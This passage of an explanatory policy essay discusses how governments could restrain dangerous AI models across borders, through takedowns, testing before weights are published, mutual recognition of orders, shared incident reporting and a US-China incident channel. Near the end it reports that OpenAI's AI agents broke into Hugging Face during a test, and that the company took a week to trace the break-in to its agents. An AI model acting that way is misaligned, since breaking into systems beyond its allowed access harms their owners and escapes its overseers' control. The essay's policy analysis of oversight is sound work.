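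A government could still make a dangerous model harder to get and use by ordering websites to take it down and cloud companies to stop running it. This would reduce casual misuse, and it could matter a good deal for a very large model that needs expensive computers. It would do little against a determined group that already has a copy and the hardware to run it. American export rules also generally don't apply to published technology.

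A supervisor therefore has to act before publication. It could let a developer offer a new model only through its own servers for a few months while outsiders test it, and allow the weights to be published only if the tests find nothing serious. This would slow down researchers and small companies, which benefit from being able to inspect and adapt open models freely. It would also fail if developers in another country published an equally capable model. The same limits apply to stolen weights, except that the thief may keep the theft secret.

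### What governments could agree

The most ambitious remedy is mutual recognition, under which one country enforces another's orders. British banking law has a version of this. When a foreign authority restructures a failing bank, the Bank of England must decide whether to recognise the action, and can refuse on grounds such as harm to financial stability in Britain. In the example, Japan could recognise the European order and stop the model in the Japanese data centre.

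No comparable agreement exists for AI developers, and countries would be unwise to recognize each other's orders automatically, because some orders are political. A California judge found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and few allies would have wanted to help. A more cautious agreement could make recognition temporary. The host country would suspend the model for a week, review the evidence, and extend the suspension only if its own law allowed. Countries would first have to pass such laws. Japan could not join today because its AI law contains no enforcement powers.

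Shared incident reporting is more realistic. California and the EU each have their own deadlines and definition of an incident. A common form, sent to every participating authority at once, would save companies work and give host authorities the same warning as the home authority. The main drawback is that each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, so the first report should leave out the details of any working attack.

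The American, British, Japanese and South Korean governments, among others, belong to an international network of AI testing institutes. The network has run joint tests and could grow into something like a supervisory college. But most of its members have no power to give orders, whereas the supervisors in a banking college can each act in their own country on what they have learned.

China isn't a member. For incidents involving Chinese developers, the main hope is the dialogue that Washington announced after the September summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, along with a channel for reporting AI incidents. Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. The American name for the talks includes "Super Intelligence", while the Chinese name uses just "AI".

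A channel like this could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, though it can't stop a model. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company during a test, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, Beijing would have good reason to suspect a US government attack. A quick, credible message could explain what had happened. But Washington would need to know about the incident before it could send one, and OpenAI took a week to connect its agents to the Hugging Face break-in.
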